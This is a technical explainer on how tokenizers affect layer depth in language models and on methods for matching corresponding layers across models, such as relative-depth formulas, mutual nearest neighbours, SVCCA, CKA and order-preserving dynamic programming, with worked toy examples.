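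Kaplan and colleagues provide some evidence against averaging the pieces instead. They added multi-token words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary and derived the new vectors either from last-token activations or by averaging the pieces' vocabulary vectors. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted the next token correctly 53.2 per cent of the time with the first method and 21.1 per cent with the second, compared with 53.5 per cent before the change. However, the averaged vectors had not passed through any layers, so the result does not rule out averaging activations from the middle of a model.

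### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Training also adapts a model to its own tokenizer, and experiments on a single model cannot show this effect. *TokSuite* addresses this with 14 models trained with tokenizers from existing systems. The models share the same architecture, training settings and document order, and each has about a billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables.

The starting weights also match as far as possible. The researchers merged the 14 vocabularies into one "super vocabulary", comparing entries by their bytes, and gave each entry one random starting vector. Each model then took the vectors for its own entries:

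$$E_i(x) = E_{SV}(m_i(x))$$

Here $m_i$ converts model $i$'s ID for token $x$ into the token's ID in the super vocabulary, and $E_{SV}$ looks up the vector for that ID. If two tokenizers both contain "dog", the token starts with the same vector in both models, though the two vectors can diverge during training. Most other weights also start the same.

Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed: it was 100 gigabytes for the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer and 477 gigabytes for XGLM's. The researchers trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found the same patterns of robustness. This check covered only behaviour, so differences in the amount of text could still affect a comparison of activations.

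*TokSuite* compares the models' behaviour on easy questions and on versions of them with typos, unusual characters and other changes. The average relative loss of accuracy ranged from 17 per cent with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 27 per cent with Tekken. The TokenMonster model was also the least accurate on the unaltered questions, at 76 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the best model. Later tests in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) found a larger gap on ANALOGICAL, an English benchmark where chance is 25 per cent. The model with mBERT's tokenizer scored 36 per cent, while the other 13 scored between 70 and 82 per cent.

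Differences in behaviour can also come from the tokenizer. Decorative Unicode lettering reduced accuracy by 53 per cent on average, but by only 11 per cent with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such characters to ordinary ones before the model receives them. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether layer 8 of one model corresponds to layer 8 of another.

### Where translations come to match

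*Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) provides evidence that tokenizers affect depth. The researchers trained 39 models, each with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. Sixteen of the models are bilingual, pairing English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer has 65,536 entries, but the researchers built them from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more entries for each and generally splits words into fewer pieces.

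The researchers compared the two languages inside each model using MEXA, a score that Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) had introduced. It is the share of sentences whose translation is the closest match in both directions. For $n$ pairs of translated sentences, the score at layer $l$ is

$$\mu(l)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(s_{ii}>\max_{j\neq i}\{s_{ij},s_{ji}\}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, each sentence's translation is on the diagonal:

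| | German 1 | German 2 | German 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| English 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| English 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The first and third pairs pass because 0.90 and 0.85 are the highest values in their rows and columns. The second fails because English 2 is closer to German 1 than to its own translation. The score is therefore 2/3, or 0.67.

Each sentence's vector is a weighted average of its token vectors. Later tokens count for more because their vectors incorporate more of the sentence. With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Kargaran and colleagues compare similarities instead of reporting raw values because, in some languages, unrelated sentences are almost as similar as translations. With 100 random pairs, each has a 1 in 199 chance of passing this comparison, so a score of 0.90 is very unlikely to be luck.

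For English and German, the score reached 0.90 earlier when the tokenizer covered fewer languages:

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with a score of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

The shift is three of the model's 16 layers. Von Rad and colleagues give this threshold result only for English and German. For the other languages, they report the average score over layers 0 to 8, which also generally rose as coverage narrowed. The exceptions were French, whose score changed little between the 20-language and five-language tokenizers, and Chinese, whose score fell between five languages and two. The researchers suggest that a fairly small set of characters already covers most written Chinese, so extra entries add little.

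Part of the improvement may come from better models, since a tokenizer that splits less lets a model train on more text for the same number of tokens. Von Rad and colleagues found that about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained after they adjusted for several measures of model quality. They call this a robustness check rather than proof, and they trained only one model per configuration.

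Sentence length may also matter. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the similarity between averaged vectors depends on how many tokens are averaged, and the tokenizers here split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. MEXA cancels any change that affects all sentence pairs equally, but not one that affects some pairs more than others. Repeating the measurement with only each sentence's last token would help rule out a length effect.

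The choice of threshold could also exaggerate the shift. If the score rises by 0.02 per layer near 0.90, an improvement of 0.06 at every layer would make it cross the threshold three layers earlier, even if each layer's function barely changed. This is plausible because scores in layers 9 to 15 were already high with both the 419-language and five-language tokenizers.

Von Rad and colleagues also converted intermediate activations into token predictions and recorded the first layer at which the prediction matched the model's final output. This measurement uses neither averaging nor a threshold. The match generally occurred about 0.2 to 2 layers earlier with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one. The effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that the tokenizer changes the depth at which the model's final prediction forms.

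Closer alignment did not make bilingual training more useful. The researchers compared the prediction error after training on both languages with the error after training on one. Averaged across the language pairs, the change in error for each tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the mean for all four tokenizers.

### From languages inside a model to layers across models

If translations come to match at the same stage of processing in every model, layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer should correspond to layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer. Pairing the models by relative depth would then be off by three layers. Von Rad and colleagues did not test this; they compared English with German inside each model, whereas activation alignment compares the same sentence in two models. A change in the German activations alone could also raise their score, and the English activations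 of the two models might then still correspond layer for layer.

A direct test would compare models that have the same number of layers and differ only in their tokenizers:

1. Run both models on the same held-out text and keep the residual stream after every layer at each shared boundary.
2. For every pair of layers, train a stitch in each direction and measure its error on new documents.
3. For each layer of the first model, find the best-matching layer of the second and record the difference in layer number.
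4. Do the same for pairs of models with the same tokenizer but different random starting weights, to see how much the best match varies by chance.
5. Repeat the comparison with checkpoints that have trained on equal amounts of text.

If tokenizers shift the layer correspondence, the differences in step 3 should be larger than those in step 4 and mostly in the same direction. Comparing words that both models keep whole with words that only one splits would show whether word assembly is the cause. If it is, the shift should be concentrated at the split words and in the early layers.

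The choice of similarity measure also matters. Centred kernel alignment, a common alternative to the stitch, compares the similarities between inputs in one set of activations with those in another. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reports an average alignment score of 0.9997 between English and French at shared token positions in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. Scores this close to the maximum of 1 would make it hard to tell the best-matching layer from its neighbours.

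The *TokSuite* models could be used for a first attempt, but they share starting weights, so their layers may correspond more closely than those of unrelated models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) describes another promising set, built for *TokEval*. Its models use 24 tokenizers and were trained on the same documents in the same order. Nine configurations have a second random seed, which step 4 requires. No 2026 study appears to have run the full test.

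## Which layers resemble each other in released models

The models that researchers most want to compare differ in tokenizer, depth, width and training data all at once. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for corresponding layers in 24 such models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII. The models are open-weight (anyone can download their weights) and have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other.

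### Comparing layers by their nearest neighbours

Each model received the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages dominated by news. The researchers kept the activation after each layer at the last token of each text. Using one vector per text avoids having to match tokens between models, but the survey therefore provides no evidence about earlier positions in the text.

Vectors of different widths cannot be compared entry by entry, so Wolfram and Schein compared which texts lie close together. For each text and each layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors, judged by cosine similarity. Their measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of these neighbours that two layers have in common:

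$$M_k(f,g)=\frac{1}{kn}\sum_{x}\left|N_k(x,f)\cap N_k(x,g)\right|$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two layers, $n$ is the number of texts, and $N_k(x,f)$ is the set of the $k$ texts closest to text $x$ at layer $f$. The measure requires no trained map, and rotating or rescaling one model's vectors leaves it unchanged. In this invented example, there are five texts and $k$ is 2:

| Text | Neighbours in Model A | Neighbours in Model B | In common |
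|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 2 |

The layers share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. Choosing two neighbours at random from four possible ones would give 0.5 on average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the largest possible improvement on it, which gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In the survey, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ = 10/2,047, or about 0.005, so the correction hardly changes the score.

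One of the survey's texts is about training for ice climbing. Seven of its ten neighbours were the same at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and many of these texts ended by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Six were the same at layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama had no neighbours in common, so the neighbours changed completely between those layers, and they changed in largely the same way in Gemma.

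The first of these matches pairs layers at different relative depths. Llama's layer 10 is 31 per cent of the way through its 32 layers, while Gemma's layer 20 is 48 per cent of the way through its 42. Matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

### Testing for a diagonal

An affinity matrix holds the scores for all pairs of layers from two models, with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. The matrix for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B has 32 × 42 = 1,344 cells, and pairing 24 models produces 276 matrices. If layers correspond in order, the highest scores run diagonally from the first layers to the last. Wolfram and Schein found this pattern across the survey, and it persisted even with $k$ = 1 in a check on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The best-matching middle layers were about as similar as the best-matching early and late ones.

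A rectangular matrix has no exact diagonal. For a deeper model with $n$ layers and a shallower one with $m$, the researchers defined a generalized diagonal that contains the cells for layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one where

$$j \le i \le j+n-m$$

In the toy case, where Model A has 4 layers and Model B has 6, layer 2 of Model A matches layer 3 of Model B by relative depth, layer 2 counting from the bottom, and layer 4 counting from the top.

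Average similarity was higher on the generalized diagonal than off it for every pair of models. How much this reveals depends on the two depths, because the region covers a share $(n-m+1)/n$ of the matrix:

| Pair | Layers | Share of cells on the generalized diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 32 and 32 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 32 and 42 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B | 32 and 80 | 61% |
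| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-70B | 16 and 80 | 81% |

In the last case, the off-diagonal cells involve only the first 15 and last 15 layers of the 80-layer model. Every possible match for the 50 layers in between counts as diagonal, so a higher average on the diagonal is only weak evidence of which layers match.

To check that the difference was not due to chance, Wolfram and Schein first ran a one-sided t-test on each matrix, and the largest p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁷. But a t-test assumes that the cells are independent, whereas all the cells in a row depend on the same layer's activations, and neighbouring rows are similar because each layer only adds to the residual stream. The 2,560 cells for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B come from 112 layers, so the test greatly overstates the evidence.

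The researchers therefore used a block bootstrap, which builds a new matrix of the same size from overlapping 5 × 5 blocks drawn at random from the original, with repeats allowed. This keeps most neighbouring cells together but destroys the large-scale arrangement. They made 100,000 scrambled versions of each matrix and counted how often the difference between the on-diagonal and off-diagonal averages was at least as large as in the original. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484. Because the claim is that every pair has a diagonal, it depends on the pair with the weakest evidence, so testing 276 pairs requires no further correction.

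With 10 × 10 blocks, the largest p-value rose to 0.0154, which suggests that similarity between cells extends beyond five layers and may extend beyond ten. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) found that the middle layers of a single model form a block of closely similar layers. The average on the diagonal would also be higher if layers in the first half of one model merely resembled those in the first half of the other, and likewise for the second halves. The test is therefore good evidence that layers correspond in order, but not that each layer has its own counterpart.

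Related training may explain part of the result. Nine of the 24 models are versions of Llama and six are versions of Gemma, and in 60 of the 276 pairs both models come from the same family. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* excludes such pairs because models in a family share training data, tokenizers and training recipes. The diagonal also appears in the other 216 pairs, but different companies probably train on many of the same web pages. Shared training data would not make the correspondence less useful for aligning these models, but models trained on very different text might not have it.

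### Where the correspondence stretches

In the affinity matrix between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers match almost one to one. A long run of Llama's middle layers then corresponds to a short run of Mistral's, so the diagonal is far from straight. The late layers are all fairly similar to one another, which makes the diagonal faint there. Wolfram and Schein describe this pattern as typical and report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one. They suggest that the early layers parse the input, which a model of any size has to do, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress. They did not test this explanation.

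One-to-one matching would pair layer 12 of Mistral-7B with layer 12 of Llama-3.1-70B, while matching by relative depth would pair it with layer 30. Wolfram and Schein also report that the best matches stay close to the same relative depth in every pair, which is hard to reconcile with one-to-one matching here. Both descriptions come from reading plots. The two methods differ much less for models of similar depth. Layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B would go with layer 12 of Gemma-2-9B under one-to-one matching and with layer 16 under relative depth.

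Other evidence suggests that models go through their stages at different rates. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared the layers within each of five models, using centred kernel alignment (CKA) and several measures of what the activations predict. It found that the intermediate stage covers a different range of depths in each model. Llama-3.1-8B has mostly finished the initial transition by layer 4. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that CKA patterns within a model are much the same on different datasets but differ between models.

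Choosing the best match for each layer creates another problem, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) call the depth confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The highest of many scores tends to be high even when the models are unrelated, and deeper models have more scores to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger et al. repeatedly shuffle the texts in one model, search all the layer pairs again, and record the highest score. The best match from the unshuffled texts has to beat these scores.

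Gröger and colleagues also give a reason to prefer mutual nearest neighbours to CKA for a survey like this one. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours depends only on $k$ and the number of texts, while that of CKA grows with the models' width relative to the number of texts. With 2,048 texts and widths in the thousands, uncorrected CKA scores could be high even for unrelated activations. When vision models were compared with language models, agreement on nearest neighbours remained after correction for chance, but the trend towards greater CKA similarity in larger models largely disappeared.

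### Different texts give different patterns

Wolfram and Schein repeated the survey with film reviews, Wikipedia introductions, books in English and German, instructions and exam questions. Film reviews gave much the same diagonal pattern as the original web pages, but the pattern was less consistent on the other kinds of text.

They also gave English book passages to one model and the German translations to the other. Similarity was lower than within one language, and only a weak diagonal remained. Middle layers were more similar to other middle layers than to early or late ones. This is consistent with *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which explains why translated sentences are most similar in the middle layers of a multilingual model. In this theory, languages differ on the surface but share abstract structure, which the middle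 layers represent. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues also predicted, and confirmed in pretrained models, that similarity between languages increases after subtracting from each layer whatever a linear map can predict from the layer before. The same subtraction might sharpen an affinity matrix, since it removes much of what neighbouring layers share.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, affected the late layers most. On web text, each layer of Gemma-2-9B closely resembled the same layer of its instruction-tuned version. On prompts that test instruction following, the later layers were much less similar. Checking layer correspondence only on web text would therefore miss the sort of difference that model diffing is meant to find.

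One test used 2,048 strings of 100 random characters. Different models still had many neighbours in common, but their layers did not match up by depth. Early layers resembled late ones, and middle layers did not match between models. Early and late layers both grouped the strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc", for example, were neighbours. Early and late layers presumably do different work, so two layers with the same neighbours may be at quite different stages of processing.

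### Does a deeper model compute anything new?

If the layers of a shallow model correspond in order to those of a deep one, the deep model may be doing the same work in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this idea in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with two Qwen 2.5 models that share a tokenizer. The smaller has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the larger has 14 billion and 48. They trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ from every layer $m$ of the smaller model to every layer $l$ of the larger, and measured the relative error:

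$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B}-f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert}$$

When Csordás and colleagues predicted a larger model's activations from a smaller model's, the predictions were clearly best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model probably spreads the same computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the activations of those layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

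This is stronger evidence about which layers match than about what they compute. The error depends mostly on the largest components of the activation, so a new computation that changed only a small part of the vector would barely affect it. The proportional match also differs from Wolfram and Schein's account of the early layers. If the first 15 layers of the Qwen models matched one to one, layer 15 would be 54 per cent of the way through one model and 31 per cent through the other. The accounts could differ because they use different measures or because both Qwen models come from one family.

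Evidence other than linear maps also supports spreading. In Llama-3.1-70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half generally change the residual stream much less than those in the first. Skipping one of these layers at earlier tokens had little effect on how the model processed later tokens. The model did not rely more on later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that required more facts. They infer that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token, which would help explain why late layers are hard to tell apart in the survey. Smaller models that they trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so the fixed use of depth may come from how language models are trained.

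Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same transition in Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined it in several ways, and two of them gave these relative depths for the instruction-tuned models on a test of everyday reasoning:

| Parameters | Layers | Layers start to strengthen existing content | Top predictions start to match the final ones |
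|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 61% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 64% | 93–96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 58% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 69% | 97% |

The last column is based on the overlap between the top five tokens, except that the lower figure for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from comparing the full probability distributions. The first transition shows no clear trend with model size, while the second comes somewhat later in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For one 28-layer model, comparing full distributions put the transition at layer 20 on the reasoning test and layer 1 on maths problems.

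*TokenPrint* (2026) found a similar drift in other families by comparing the top 20 tokens predicted from intermediate layers with each model's final top 20. In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, the predictions settled at a later relative depth in larger models. Pythia did not show this shift. At three quarters of the depth, the overlap was 0.45, 0.47 and 0.44 for models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models were trained on identical data in identical order, so size alone does not seem to cause the shift. Matching layers by relative depth may therefore work best between models with the same training recipe.

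### Other models and measures without a diagonal

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (*Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, 2026) found a less regular pattern in four small transformers and a state-space model, which processes text without attention. At five relative depths, they measured how well the distances between 160 short texts in one model correlated with those in another. The correlation averaged 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the models and about 0.65 at the final layer. They conclude that pairing middle layers by number is not meaningful.

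Wolfram and Schein found no such dip in the middle, but differences between the two studies could explain this. Gabriel and colleagues compared only equal relative depths, so a better match may have existed at another layer. They also averaged the activations over all tokens. In three of the transformers, the first token had the largest middle-layer vector in every text, so it may have strongly influenced the average. However, the researchers report that the averages showed none of the distortions they saw with single tokens.

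With some measures, language models have no clear diagonal at all. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested whether the step from one text to another points in the same direction in two models. After fitting a rotation between the models, they computed

$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\; b_i-b_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for text $i$. Pairs of vision models had a diagonal. Pairs of language models had high similarity across much of the layer grid, especially among middle and deep layers. Shang and colleagues did not compute mutual nearest neighbours, and they used averaged activations from image captions, so the measure may not be the only reason for the difference.

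The choice of measure is still a plausible reason. The ten nearest of 2,047 texts are only the closest half a per cent, so small changes to the vectors can change which texts are nearest without changing the broad directions between texts. Mutual nearest neighbours would then distinguish layers that the other measure treats as alike. Wolfram and Schein cite three papers from 2023 and 2024 whose measures showed no diagonal. CKA can show one, at least within a family. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and found the highest CKA scores along the diagonal.

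None of these measures tests whether two layers use their information in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models and describes language models with similar representations but different reasoning. Two layers can group the same texts together while later layers use those groupings differently. Testing for this would require changing the activations and observing what each model does next.

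## Rules for choosing the matching layer

A stitch or an ordinary crosscoder takes one layer from each model, so researchers must still choose a pair of layers even when the affinity matrix has a clear diagonal. Their rules for choosing range from a one-line formula to a trained network. The toy models with 4 and 6 layers show how much the chosen pair can depend on the rule.

### Rules that need only the layer counts

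The simplest rule pairs layers at equal relative depth. Let $k_A$ be the number of layers that an activation has passed through in Model A, and let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the two depths. The matching layer in Model B is

$$k_B=\left\lfloor \frac{L_B}{L_A}\,k_A \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the toy case, layer 3 of Model A goes with layer 4 of Model B (4.5 rounded down). Sudakov and colleagues take this version from Command-V, an earlier method for transferring interventions between models, and use it as a baseline. The rule costs nothing because it requires no activations. For the same reason, it gives the same answer for any two models with these depths, however they were trained.

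Fu and colleagues count from the last layer instead, which they call terminal alignment. The last layers go together, then the second-to-last layers, and so on:

$$k_B = k_A + (L_B - L_A)$$

Layers 2 and 3 of Model A now pair with layers 4 and 5 of Model B, and Model B's first two layers have no partner. The rule prioritizes deeper layers, which typically carry more abstract content. Fu and colleagues chose it because it is simpler than equal relative depth and worked slightly better in their experiments. It looks least plausible for early layers when the models differ greatly in depth. It would match the first layer of a 16-layer model with layer 65 of an 80-layer model, but Wolfram and Schein found that early layers tend to match from the bottom up.

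### Choosing the highest similarity score

A researcher who has activations from both models can fix a layer of Model A, score every layer of Model B against it and keep the highest-scoring one. Chen and colleagues chose the layers for their stitches this way. They picked a layer of the smaller model arbitrarily, then searched the larger model for its partner by computing a score called SVCCA on a small sample of tokens.

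SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It compares two tables of activations, $X$ and $Y$, which have one row per aligned pair and columns that average zero:

1. Find the directions in which the rows of $X$ vary most, and keep enough of them to account for most of the variance, such as 99 per cent. Do the same for $Y$.
2. Find a weighted sum of the kept directions in $X$ and another in $Y$ whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. Record the correlation, then look for the next pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
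3. Average the recorded correlations.

SVCCA's second step ignores every invertible linear change to the activations, including rotation, stretching and mixing of directions. The first step doesn't, because stretching can change which directions have enough variance to be kept. The full score is therefore certain to stay the same only under rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling. Chen and colleagues chose SVCCA because it takes little compute, measures how linearly related two layers are and allows for noise in the low-variance directions.

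Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the similarities between rows. As *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* sets out, the calculation builds a table of similarities between all the rows of $X$, another for $Y$, centres both, and measures how closely the two tables agree. In its linear form, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

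where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but stretching one direction more than another changes it.

**A few strong directions.** CKA can be close to 1 even if two layers have little in common. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th main direction, $\mu_j$ for the variance of $Y$ along its $j$-th, and $c_{ij}$ for the correlation between the two. Then

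$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,c_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Suppose each of two layers has one direction with variance 100 and 50 directions with variance 1. The strong directions correlate perfectly, and the weak ones are uncorrelated. CKA is 10,000/10,050, or 0.995, although 50 of the 51 directions are unrelated. SVCCA with a 99 per cent threshold keeps the strong direction and 49 weak ones, so it gives 1/50, or 0.02. Neither number describes the layers well. Variances this uneven are plausible in language models, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had to exclude a few activations with very large norms.

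**Too few samples.** With 500 tokens, each direction is a list of 500 values that sum to zero, so the directions lie in a 499-dimensional space. If SVCCA keeps 300 directions from each layer, the two sets must overlap in at least 300 + 300 − 499 = 101 dimensions, so at least 101 of the 300 correlations are exactly 1, even if the activations are random numbers. For unrelated activations, the expected mean squared correlation is the larger number of kept directions divided by 499, here about 0.6. If SVCCA keeps more directions from a candidate layer than from the fixed layer, the candidate therefore gets a higher score by chance, and a search for the maximum will tend to favour it. The shuffling check that Gröger and colleagues use would show how high the best score can get by chance.

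Neighbouring layers often have almost the same score. If layers 9, 10 and 11 score 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91, a different layer could easily score highest on another sample of texts. Repeating the search on resampled documents would show how stable the choice is. *Lngram* (2026) averages over the several layers with the highest CKA instead of relying on the single best one. It compares a mixture-of-experts model with a version that has an added memory module, and finds that most layers of the modified model resemble somewhat deeper layers of the original, a shift that matching layers by number would miss.

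### Published choices against the formulas

The table compares the two formulas with the three pairs that Chen and colleagues chose by SVCCA. The last two rows are the examples that Wolfram and Schein used to illustrate shared nearest neighbours. Each layer number is the number of layers an activation has passed through.

| Models | Depths | Published pair | Relative depths | Equal relative depth predicts | Counting from the last layer predicts |
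|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 6 and 12 | 3 and 4 | 50% and 33% | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 12 and 24 | 6 and 10 | 50% and 42% | 12 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 26 and 42 | 20 and 33 | 77% and 79% | 32 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 32 and 42 | 10 and 20 | 31% and 48% | 13 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 32 and 42 | 30 and 40 | 94% and 95% | 39 | 40 |

Within a family, the layers chosen using SVCCA are at most two layers from equal relative depth and three to eight layers from terminal alignment. Two layers is still a sixth of the depth of Pythia-160M. Across families, terminal alignment fits better, matching both Llama and Gemma examples exactly. That could be a coincidence, because Wolfram and Schein picked these layers as illustrations and do not claim that layer 20 is the best match for layer 10. The late pair also fits equal relative depth almost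 as well.

The table also depends on how Chen and colleagues number their layers. They list the Pythia pair as layers 3 and 4, with activations taken before each layer. Their training cost estimates refer to the same vectors as coming after layers 2 and 3. The table assumes the numbering starts at zero, as it does in most software for these models, so the activations have passed through 3 of 6 layers in one model and 4 of 12 in the other. If the numbering started at one, they would have passed through only 2 and 3 layers. Equal relative depth would then predict a match after 4 layers of the 12-layer model, and the gap would be one layer instead of two.

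Misreading "before" as "after" moves both Pythia activations one layer deeper, to 4 of 6 and 5 of 12. One layer is a larger share of the smaller model, so the gap in relative depth grows from 17 to 25 percentage points.

The formulas can introduce the same error. Yun and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both divide by $L-1$ instead of $L$ when defining relative depth, so that the first layers match and the last layers match. But Yun and colleagues number layers from one, while Fu and colleagues number them from zero. Entering "6" for GPT-2 small without converting it to the formula's numbering gives layer 11 of GPT-2 medium with Yun and colleagues' formula and layer 13 with Fu and colleagues'. Simple proportion gives 12. Stating how many layers each activation has passed through would remove the ambiguity.

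### Finding a path through the whole matrix

Choosing the best match separately for each layer can send several layers of one model to the same layer of the other, or match them out of order. This invented affinity matrix for the toy models shows the second problem:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
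| A3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The highest scores match A2 with B4 and A3 with B3, which reverses the layer order. Requiring one-to-one matches would not prevent this. The Hungarian algorithm, the standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment, would return the same pairs because it ignores order.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, add the requirement that matches stay in order. They also match the first layers with each other and the last layers with each other. Their method is dynamic programming, which solves the problem for the first few layers and extends the solution one layer at a time. Let $T(i,j)$ be the best total similarity for the first $i$ layers of Model A using only the first $j$ layers of Model B. Either layer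 $j$ has no partner, or it is the partner of layer $i$, so

$$T(i,j)=\max\{\,T(i,j-1),\; T(i-1,j-1)+s_{ij}\,\}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two layers. (Nguyen and colleagues minimise dissimilarity, which comes to the same thing.) For the toy matrix:

1. Match A1 with B1, for a total of 0.90.
2. For A2, the best total is 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 if only B2 is available. It is still 1.70 with B3 and rises to 0.90 + 0.82 = 1.72 with B4.
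3. For A3, matching B3 gives 1.70 + 0.85 = 2.55. B4 gives 1.70 + 0.75 = 2.45, and B5 gives 1.72 + 0.70 = 2.42. The best is 2.55.
4. Match A4 with B6, for a final total of 3.45, then trace the choices back: A3 with B3, A2 with B2 and A1 with B1.

Keeping the layers in order costs only 0.02 compared with the crossed matches, which total 3.47. The four rules now give four different answers:

| Rule | Partner of A2 | Partner of A3 |
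|---|---|---|
| Equal relative depth | B3 | B4 |
| Counting from the last layer | B4 | B5 |
| Highest score for each layer | B4 | B3 |
| Order-preserving path | B2 | B3 |

Once the affinity matrix exists, finding the path takes time proportional to $L_A L_B$, and the Hungarian algorithm takes longer by a factor of the smaller depth. Both are fast for models with fewer than a hundred layers, and computing the affinity matrix takes far longer. A more serious drawback is that the path algorithm always returns layers in order, even from a matrix of random numbers, so an ordered path is no evidence that the layers correspond in order. One-to-one matching also leaves the deeper model's extra layers without partners. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, that would be 48 of the larger model's 80 layers.

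Two variants relax this restriction. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) divides the deeper model into runs of consecutive, similar layers and matches each run with one layer of the shallower model. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lets the path move along one model while staying at the same layer of the other, but penalizes each such step. Every cell on the path adds its similarity to the total, so longer paths would tend to score higher if the penalty were too small.

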